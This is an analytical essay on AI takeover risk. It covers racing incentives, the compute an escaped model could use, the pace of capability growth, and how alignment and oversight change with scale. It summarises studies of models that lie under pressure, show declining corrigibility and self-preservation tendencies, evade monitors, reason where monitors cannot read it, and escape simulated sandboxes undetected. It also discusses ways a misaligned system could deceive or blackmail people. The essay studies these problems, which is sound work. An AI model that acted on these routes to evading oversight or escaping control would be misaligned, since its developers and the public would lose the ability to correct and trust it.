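A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

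In November Anthropic slowed down without such an agreement, postponing the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage of his essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei gives two main aims for the delay, which are to improve the security that protects the model's weights and to improve the model's alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

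The simple game would not predict this, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong for Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains it as a "Race to the Top", in which a company known for responsible practices attracts good staff and rivals copy the practices to compete for the same people. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them. He reports that those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Investors did not visibly punish the delay either. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have caused the rise.

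A single voluntary delay is limited evidence that developers will hold back when more is at stake. Anthropic itself decided on the delay and will judge whether it has made enough progress. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. Amodei now wants legislation that would block developers from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

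The decision changes when Anthropic trains the model, and perhaps how well the company aligns and protects it, but training could take the same number of operations in January as in November. Training a model also takes the same number of operations whether or not the developer then releases it. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on such choices. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits this part of Carlsmith's estimate well, since the probability of deployment is largely a forecast of what developers will decide.

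### How many copies can run

Once a misaligned system is trying to gain power, the hardware it can use affects how much work it can do. Suppose the system has 1 trillion parameters (N) and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens (D). By a common rule of thumb, training it took about 6 × N × D operations, or 1.2 × 10^26. Generating text takes about 2 × N operations per token, or 2 trillion.

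If the developer's chips completed the training in 100 days, they performed about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. At the same speed they could generate about 7 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 140,000 copies of the model each producing 50 tokens a second. The actual number would be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. The table compares this case with two others that have the same training compute.

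| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Hardware available | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | All the chips used for training | 140,000 |
| 100 billion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | All the chips used for training | 1.4 million |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | A thousandth of those chips | 140 |

The smaller model needs a tenth as much compute to run, so the same chips support ten times as many copies. A system that escaped with access to a thousandth of the chips could run 140 copies. The number of copies therefore varies by a factor of 10,000, although all three models would have the same status under a compute trigger.

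Extra hardware could also let each copy think for longer about a problem. Mowshowitz quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their AIs with about 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. If that is approximately right, an agent with unrestricted use of a company's data centres could do far more than an identical agent working for an ordinary customer.

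Running many copies of an AI system would not guarantee that it could take control. Carlsmith points out that a system may be better than any individual human at a task and still lose to the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have aligned AI to help them. But copies of one system might share information and coordinate much better than people do.

### How fast capability rises

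Faster progress gives people less time to respond. Carlsmith distinguishes a sudden leap in ability, which discussions of AI takeover often assume, from other kinds of rapid progress. Progress might be fast but follow earlier trends, or it might leave one group far ahead of everyone else. AI might also drive progress by doing AI research, and that feedback could either lead to explosive growth or fade. He thinks humans could lose control without any of these developments, but that rapid progress would make losing control more likely.

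When progress is faster, a lead of a few months gives a developer a larger advantage. Suppose capability depends on effective compute, which grows fourfold a year. A developer six months ahead of its rivals then has twice as much effective compute as they do. If effective compute grows sixteenfold a year instead, the same lead gives the developer four times as much. A misaligned system that gained access to the leader's resources would have the same advantage. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from early failures. If an incident takes months to discover, the system involved may already be several generations old.

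Lorica reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration of AI progress at Anthropic. They are less certain about the size of the acceleration. Their estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The result surprised some close observers. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

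Anthropic's policy treats AI's contribution separately from that of compute. According to Cotra, the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" has two parts. First, overall capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors this autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low but thought that those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

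Compute may still limit how long the acceleration lasts. The model by Whitfill and colleagues links progress closely to compute, but it assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves algorithms ever faster without much more hardware. A shortage of chips would slow everything down if that assumption is right, but capability could rise very quickly on nearly constant hardware if it is wrong. In either case, the important quantity is a company's total research compute, including thousands of experiments that never become part of a released model. The training compute of its latest model is only part of that total.

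Competition also makes the speed of progress harder to judge from outside. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information from the assessment because the information could help other developers move faster.

### Access to chips and the human response

People could try to stop a misaligned system by denying it hardware. If the system tried to build its own advanced chip factories, they would cost billions of dollars and be hard to hide. It could instead try to use existing computers, which Carlsmith thinks may be plentiful by then but also in high demand. If it had copied itself onto an unknown number of machines, governments might have to shut down the internet or destroy existing computers to remove it. They might decide that this would do too much harm and try to share power with the system, but Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last.

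The success of such an effort would depend on who owned the chips, where they were and how well their owners monitored them. A country could keep good records of every large training run without knowing what was running in its data centres. A registry of hardware or a way to shut down data centres remotely would be more useful in that emergency than knowing how much compute was used to train the system months earlier.

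Many routes to power need little computation. Carlsmith suggests that a system could pay, deceive or blackmail people, and influence elections or regulators. It might also gain power peacefully by selling goods and services. Its success would depend partly on how much of the economy ran without human workers, since automated factories and weapons would be easier for it to control. Identity checks by banks would make it harder for the system to hide money, and a public that trusted its institutions might be harder to turn against them.

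Other AI systems could help people resist a takeover attempt, or they could join it. Resistance would be easier if aligned systems were as capable as misaligned ones, but safety measures may make a system slower or more expensive. Carlsmith worries that this would put careful defenders at a disadvantage against systems without those limits. Defenders could offset the disadvantage if they controlled most of the hardware, so how chips are divided between the two sides may matter more than the total.

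Governments have begun to respond to the risk. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to Anthropic's decision to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while seeking to cooperate with China on safety. Governments have responded much sooner than they did to climate change, but neither a hotline nor an evaluator could by itself stop a system that was already spreading.

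## Does alignment get harder as training compute grows?

Larger training runs make AI models harder to check, but there is much weaker evidence that they make models more inclined to misbehave. Some tendencies worsen with scale, others improve or stay the same, and developers can change several of them with a tiny amount of extra training. Carlsmith's third premise compares how hard it is to build aligned systems with how hard it is to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The difficulty of checking matters to this comparison because flaws that nobody can see don't make a system look less attractive.

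### Three hypotheses

A model's dispositions might not depend on scale at all. Developers decide which behaviour to reward, and they can reward honesty in a small model as easily as in a large one. If this is right, small and large models trained by the same method should lie equally often, while models of the same size may differ a lot if their training methods differ.

Models' dispositions might instead worsen with scale. A more capable model is better at finding ways to score well on a flawed measure of success, and it may more reliably recognise when it is being tested. If so, when a developer trains two models with the same flawed reward, the larger one should depart further from what the developer wanted.

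Alignment might also improve as training compute grows, because more capable models understand people better. A weak model asked to tidy a customer database might delete old invoices that a stronger model would infer the company still needs. Misbehaviour that comes from misunderstanding should therefore become rarer with scale.

Each hypothesis could be right about a different disposition. The hypotheses are hard to test because developers rarely change only a model's size. A model from 2026 was usually trained with more compute than one from 2023, but its developer probably also used different data, more reinforcement learning and new rules about how it should behave. The most useful evidence therefore comes from models of different sizes that one developer trained in similar ways, and from cases where someone changed the training method but not the size.

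### Knowing what is right and doing it

Early studies gave some support to the pessimistic hypothesis. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) describes two from 2022 but calls the signs tentative. In one, larger language models more often told users what they wanted to hear and expressed a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. More training on human feedback had the same effect, so scale was not the only cause. In the other, agents learned from flawed rewards, and the more capable agents departed further from what their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly.

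A model's score on a safety test can also rise simply because the model knows more. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) estimated the training compute of 21 chat models and calculated its rank correlation with the models' scores on popular safety tests. A rank correlation is 1 if the models come in the same order on both measures, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no relationship. They scored every test so that a positive correlation means models with more compute appeared safer.

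| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.03 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Limits harm in text adventure games | −0.32 |
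| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The strongest positive correlations are for tests that mostly measure knowledge and skill. A model can do well on ETHICS by recognising that an action is wrong, even if it would take that action itself. Models with more compute did worse on the two tests that most directly measure harmful tendencies. However, the correlation for MACHIAVELLI is low by the researchers' standard, and they warn against assuming that every test of behaviour will be independent of ability.

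### Honesty under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from knowledge. They gave each model a task in which it had a reason to state something false, then asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way to establish what it believed. For instance, a model that knows the US poverty rate might have to write publicity for a politician who would like the rate to be lower. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answers. If the neutral answers were wrong, the model was inaccurate but not necessarily dishonest.

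The full set had 1,500 examples. Ten leading models of the time lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

That is weaker evidence for the pessimistic hypothesis than it looks. The honesty score counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of the questions and a large one on 90%, and each lies on 40% of the questions where it has a belief. The small model then lies on 20% of all questions and the large one on 36%, though they are equally willing to lie. Some of the trend may therefore come from larger models knowing more, rather than from their being more willing to lie.

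Ren and colleagues conclude that design decisions and fine-tuning probably explain the higher honesty scores. Their results for two DeepSeek models fit this explanation. The models were built on the same pre-trained model, but DeepSeek-V3 lied on 54% of the examples and DeepSeek-R1 on 43%. Even an instruction to be honest, placed before the task, raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by about 12 and 9 points.

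### What models say they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that, across the same set of models, some tendencies grew stronger with capability and others grew weaker. They drew pairs from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which event they would prefer. They used each model's score on a general knowledge test as a measure of scale.

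More capable models had more consistent preferences. A weak model might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a loop. The content of the preferences followed no single trend:

- Preference for outcomes that give an AI power without physical force was moderate and did not change with capability.
- Opposition to gaining power by force grew stronger, though some capable models were exceptions.
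- Willingness to have their own values changed in future, which the researchers call corrigibility, declined.

The decline in corrigibility looks the most worrying, since developers correct a misaligned system by changing its objectives. But the decline may partly result from models' preferences becoming more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models how they would rate a future in which one of their preferences had flipped, and a model that answers almost at random has few stable preferences that would lead it to rate such a future poorly. The researchers add that their results do not show models actively resisting changes. A choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to a company's computers.

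MASK, *Safetywashing* and *Utility Engineering* share several authors, and the Center for AI Safety led all three, so they are not fully independent of one another.

### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Carlsmith worries about systems that pursue the wrong objective consistently. A system that fails erratically could cause a serious accident, but it would struggle to carry out a long plan to gain power. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind of failure models produce. They usually ran every question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

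error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern.

Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which the study tested up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. In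 every setting, errors were more erratic when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause occasional industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal. However, a higher share of erratic errors is weak evidence of how large the consistent part is. Suppose a small model has a squared bias (consistent error) of 0.24 and a variance (erratic error) of 0.16, and a larger one has 0.06 and 0.14. Incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, rises from 40% to 70%. Variance hardly changes, but the consistent error falls by three quarters, which is good news for alignment.

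The good news applies only if the training objective is right. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had well-specified objectives, such as the correct answer to a question or code that passes its tests. They divide bias further into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developer wanted. Greater ability can close the first gap but not the second, because a system that perfectly pursues the wrong objective still doesn't do what the developer wanted. They worry that this second kind of bias would come to dominate in capable systems whose objectives were poorly specified.

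Erratic behaviour may also be easier to remove than a consistent flaw. When the researchers averaged a model's answers over several attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, but bias did not change. An agent acting in the world often cannot use this method because it cannot undo a step and try again, but the researchers expect other forms of error correction to have a similar effect.

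### A score for loss of control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) combines measures of capability and disposition into a single score. It tests 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five Qwen models, on 29 tasks. It groups the tasks into 13 aspects of behaviour, and those aspects into three factors.

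| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy | Choose between an AI and an equally competent human |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattack skills, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Repair faults in real software |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Recognise whether it is in training, testing or use |

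The researchers scored every task from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating more risk. They averaged the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiplied the three results:

score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.112. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities of losing control, and they are low partly because multiplying three fractions gives a small number.

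Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicted harmful behavior in 400 simulated cases, which they made by writing 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent running out of memory on a shared machine can shut down another program to free some. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful act and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not detect it. Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, so it accounts for about 71% of the variation in that rate between models. With only 13 models, the conventional 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95.

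The score was worse at predicting which scenarios would cause trouble for which models. Across all model-scenario pairs, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

Huang and colleagues multiply the factors because they think all three must be present for control to be lost. The correlation of 0.84 doesn't test that choice, since a simple average of the factors would often rank the models in much the same order. The scenarios also resemble the score, because each one combines one aspect from each of the three factors, and a failure by definition requires both a harmful act and an unsuccessful monitor. In many scenarios the instructions push the agent towards the harmful aim, so some failures may show obedience more than the model's own motive.

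### Equal capability, different behaviour

Comparing individual models is more informative about scale than the overall correlation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on the capability tasks, but GPT-5.2's failure rate in the simulations was comparatively low and Gemini 3 Pro's was higher. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but much less prone than Gemini 3 Pro to act against oversight.

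The average scores follow the same pattern, at 0.71 for situational awareness but only 0.18 for deliberate underperformance and 0.21 for sabotage. Most models could recognise that someone was monitoring them, but far fewer acted on it. The researchers suggest that alignment training may explain much of the difference. They did not have training compute figures for the leading commercial models, so this comparison holds capability roughly constant, not compute.

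According to Huang and colleagues, larger scale tends to raise the overall score, but above a certain level of capability the ranking no longer follows capability. Qwen3-14B, an older model with 14 billion parameters, was far behind the others at working autonomously and at cyberattack tasks, yet its overall score was comparable to that of MiniMax-M2.5, which has 230 billion parameters and a very different mix of the three factors. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the smaller models, had higher scores and higher failure rates than GPT-5.2 in several scenarios.

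Parameter counts are also a poor guide to training compute in this family. The largest Qwen model has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, while the 27-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters for every token. If Alibaba trained both on the same number of tokens, training the smaller model took about 1.6 times as many operations (27 ÷ 17).

Three of the Qwen models can answer either directly or after reasoning at length, and the researchers tested both modes. Reasoning raised the score for misaligned motive by 18% to 33%. For the 122-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.39, and bias towards AI was the aspect most affected. Reasoning uses more inference compute but no more training compute, so a user's choice of setting can change a model's measured dispositions even when its training compute is fixed.

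Reasoning does not make every disposition worse. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lied less often in the MASK tests than DeepSeek-V3. However, the two models were trained differently after their shared pre-training, whereas the Qwen comparison changes only the reasoning setting.

Huang and colleagues also changed the dispositions of Qwen3.5-27B by fine-tuning it on examples of better behaviour. They targeted its three weakest aspects of motive (self-preservation, bias towards AI and sycophancy) with about a thousand examples each. The average failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while the average score on five tests of general ability barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. When they covered all five aspects, the failure rate also fell to 25%, but the average ability score fell to 83.5.

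This fine-tuning took very little compute. If each example was a thousand tokens long, three passes through 3,000 examples would be 9 million tokens. Pre-training a model of the same size on 10 trillion tokens takes about a million times as many operations. The fine-tuning removed about a fifth of the failures, even though it was far too small to show up in a count of training compute. The failure rate was still 25%, so a small amount of fine-tuning helps but doesn't come close to solving the problem.

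### Can overseers keep up?

Scale makes alignment harder if it makes bad dispositions harder to detect, even if it has no effect on the dispositions themselves. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 candidate models and 200 have dangerous objectives. If tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and pass all the safe ones, 20 dangerous models remain, or 2.4% of those that pass. If tests catch only half, 100 remain, or 11%. A model that passes is then more than four times as likely to be dangerous, although the candidates' dispositions are the same.

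Developers can use AI to check AI, so much depends on whether the checkers improve as fast as the models they check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it. They gave every model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

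G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's. The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success against a much stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
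| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, opponents don't | 9.4% |

The last column is for a model 400 points ahead of its first overseer in general ability. It assumes that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and that every step must succeed.

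In three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. This is encouraging if developers always have a trusted checker about as able as the newest model. But the overseer's success rate is low when its opponent is much more able, and a training run much bigger than earlier ones could create such a gap. Backdoor Code is the least reassuring game because it most resembles the work companies now give to agents. Even in that game, stronger models did better mainly because more of their programs worked. They were no better at hiding a working flaw from the overseer.

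The games are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers point out that a model may play the part of an escaping AI well without being able to escape, and that advanced debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Unwritten reasoning

Developers currently rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. A monitor can learn a lot from this text if the model needs to write its reasoning down and has little control over what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both conditions are weakening. The researchers found that models reason better without writing when their pre-trained base model has a lower perplexity, and they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

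Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the earlier illustration of scaling laws, two hundredfold increases in training compute would lower perplexity from 10 to 7.4 and then to 6.4. Since compute predicts loss well when the training recipe stays fixed, it should also help predict how much a model can work out without showing its reasoning.

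In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum writer draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and called on all leading developers to publish measurements of both, as OpenAI has done. However, the correlation is with perplexity rather than training compute itself. Better data and algorithms can lower perplexity without extra compute, and OpenAI found that some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning.

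The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen the same trend in models it tests before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes.

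AISI also asked models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments while a monitor watched their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures measure ability more than inclination, because the researchers had told the model to try and its usual safeguards were off. Even so, it refused in 64% of all rounds. The newest model that AISI tested succeeded in 32% of its attempts, so success rates have not risen steadily.

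Scale has a less regular effect on how well models control their written reasoning. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control, but that the gains tapered off with size. Control fell quickly as models received more training after pre-training or reasoned for longer. In its November study, however, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Both results can hold if the effect of training depends on what developers reward and which data they use.

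Developers may also be able to train for readable reasoning directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that substantially restored monitorability in models after other training had made their reasoning less informative. In ordinary models, the method made monitors better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. It is less useful for tasks that a model can complete without writing down its reasoning, because a monitor can only read what the model writes.

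### What scale changes and what training changes

Of the traits relevant to this part of the risk, the ability to reason without writing out the steps is most clearly linked to pre-training scale. Factual knowledge and consistency of preferences also increase with scale or general ability. None of these is a form of misalignment, but each would make a misaligned system more dangerous or harder to catch. Training method affects lying, sycophancy and action against oversight at least as much as scale does. The evidence includes models of similar capability that behave very differently, and models whose behaviour changed after modest fine-tuning.

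This division supports a mix of the three hypotheses. Scale probably reduces failures caused by misunderstanding, does little to correct a flawed objective and makes the remaining flaws harder to find. Developers can still influence the result considerably if they can tell which behaviour to reward, but this becomes harder as models do more of their reasoning unseen.

A forecaster who expects much larger training runs therefore has some reason to raise Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, mainly because alignment will be harder to check. No study shows how many percentage points to add for a tenfold increase in compute. The tests cover lies, stated preferences and simulated misconduct, and nobody knows how well their results predict whether a system would try to take power when it had a real chance of succeeding.

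## Can the factors be multiplied if compute moves several of them?

Forecasters can multiply the probabilities even when compute affects several premises, but only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Someone who comes to expect larger training runs may need to raise the probabilities for feasibility, alignment difficulty and disempowerment together, which people can easily miss when they choose the numbers one at a time. Some critics of Carlsmith's method argue more broadly that long chains of premises produce estimates that are too low, whatever the subject.

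### The multiple-stage objection

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 1.6%, and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the forecast as its main example. Yudkowsky wrote it after Trump had passed the first four stages, when Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two but prediction markets gave 74%.

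Yudkowsky attributes such errors to three habits. People judge a later stage by the world as they see it now, instead of imagining a world where every earlier stage has already succeeded. They forget other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so each stage they add lowers the product.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the first habit can matter. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was an exceptional campaigner who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he was an ordinary one who would pass each stage 40% of the time. Seen from the start, every stage has a 50% chance, just as Silver estimated, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the chance of passing all six is

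0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6 ≈ 0.11

or about seven times Silver's product. Each success makes it more likely that Trump is the exceptional campaigner, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 50% for the first stage to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87% for the rest. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market's figure.

Nate Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it reflects the number of premises more than the evidence.

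Carlsmith's three-premise and six-premise versions both gave a risk of about 5%. If the number of premises were the whole explanation, the three-premise version should have given a risk about eight times as high. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because he tried to make the two versions agree. Soares found a small effect in his own numbers. He got 77% by multiplying three premises and 69% when he quickly filled in all six, even though he gave two of the six 100%. The product of the superforecasters' medians was also lower than their overall forecast, though that doesn't show which figure was more accurate.

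### When a long chain is justified

Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many separate things to happen. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack on New Year's Day, you should multiply several small probabilities. He thinks a good argument should have as many premises as there are separate uncertainties, and he doubts that a case for AI catastrophe can have fewer than two or three. At a minimum, someone has to build the systems, and people have to fail to control them.

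He also points out that a short argument can hide steps, so someone who directly guesses the chance of takeover may not notice how many things have to go wrong. Farnam Street quotes Daniel Kahneman's 1974 summary of studies in which people overestimated the chance that several events would all happen, because they started from the probability of a single event and did not adjust far enough. Seven steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 48% of the time, but a person starting from 90% will tend to guess higher. Guessing directly may therefore produce an estimate that is too high, although multiplying may produce one that is too low.

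Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could later be revived, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate "ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman defended multiplying probabilities in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and he saw only one likely route to success. He also noted that the method works well for businesses. To estimate how many people will buy something from a website, they routinely multiply the rates at which people visit the site, choose a product and pay for it. But a business can measure these rates on thousands of customers, and nobody can measure how often a trillion dollars of AI damage leads to human disempowerment.

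Ignoring what the steps have in common makes a chain of requirements look too unlikely, but arguments that list many separate routes to disaster can have the opposite bias, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* suggests. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain with a later essay by Soares, in which any of several conditions could cause catastrophe. Treating the routes as independent overstates the risk if they share a cause, such as ten developers all using the same safety methods.

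Carlsmith handles shared causes by making them premises. In the election example, a forecaster would ask how likely Trump was to be an exceptional campaigner and then estimate the stages separately for each case. For AI, Carlsmith suggests that very rapid progress concentrated among a few actors and general incompetence in the world's response could be shared causes. He thought the ease of alignment had little to do with when advanced systems arrive. But the two are connected if models become harder to check as they grow, because a system that barely meets the definition of an APS system may be easier to align than one far above it.

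Soares argued that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a world that has suffered such damage is probably close to losing control altogether. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this argument and had been thinking about revising his 40% estimate for disempowerment. Raising it to 60% would increase his original overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.7%.

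### Starting from what success requires

Soares suggests that forecasters also write survival as a chain of conditions. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that handles it competently. Someone trying to look moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% risk. Soares does not endorse these numbers. He uses them to show that the same cautious habits produce a high risk estimate when the chain describes survival, so a forecaster has to explain why one chain deserves more trust than the other.

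Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubts that survival needs all three conditions. For instance, people might solve alignment in ten years if the problem is easy. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving without all three, the chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. Soares's chain therefore gives a minimum probability of survival. Carlsmith's chain gives a minimum probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe can also happen in other ways. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers could conclude only that the risk is between about 5% and 77.5%.

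Eli Lifland made a related argument in his review of Carlsmith's report. Players of strategy board games often aim for a position from which they are very likely to win, and Lifland thinks forecasters should ask how humanity could reach such a position with AI. In that position, nobody would deploy a system that disempowers humanity, even as more people learn to build one. Carlsmith's premises may instead lead readers to ask whether one system or group of systems will cause a disaster. If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 40 years is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. A high probability can therefore be reasonable even though it feels overconfident.

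Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity can reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought forecasting whether the future goes well would bring in too many other issues, including misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland's argument also depends on the danger continuing from year to year. If developers learn to align their systems in the first decade, the yearly risk could fall close to zero.

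### Greenblatt's three mechanisms

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons greater capability raises the risk. He does not discuss training compute separately, but extra compute that makes a model more capable could raise the risk in all three ways.

More capable AIs may be more likely to deceive their developers strategically and work against them without anyone noticing or training the behaviour away. This is partly because they can do more reasoning that people cannot read. Greenblatt also expects future capabilities to come increasingly from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

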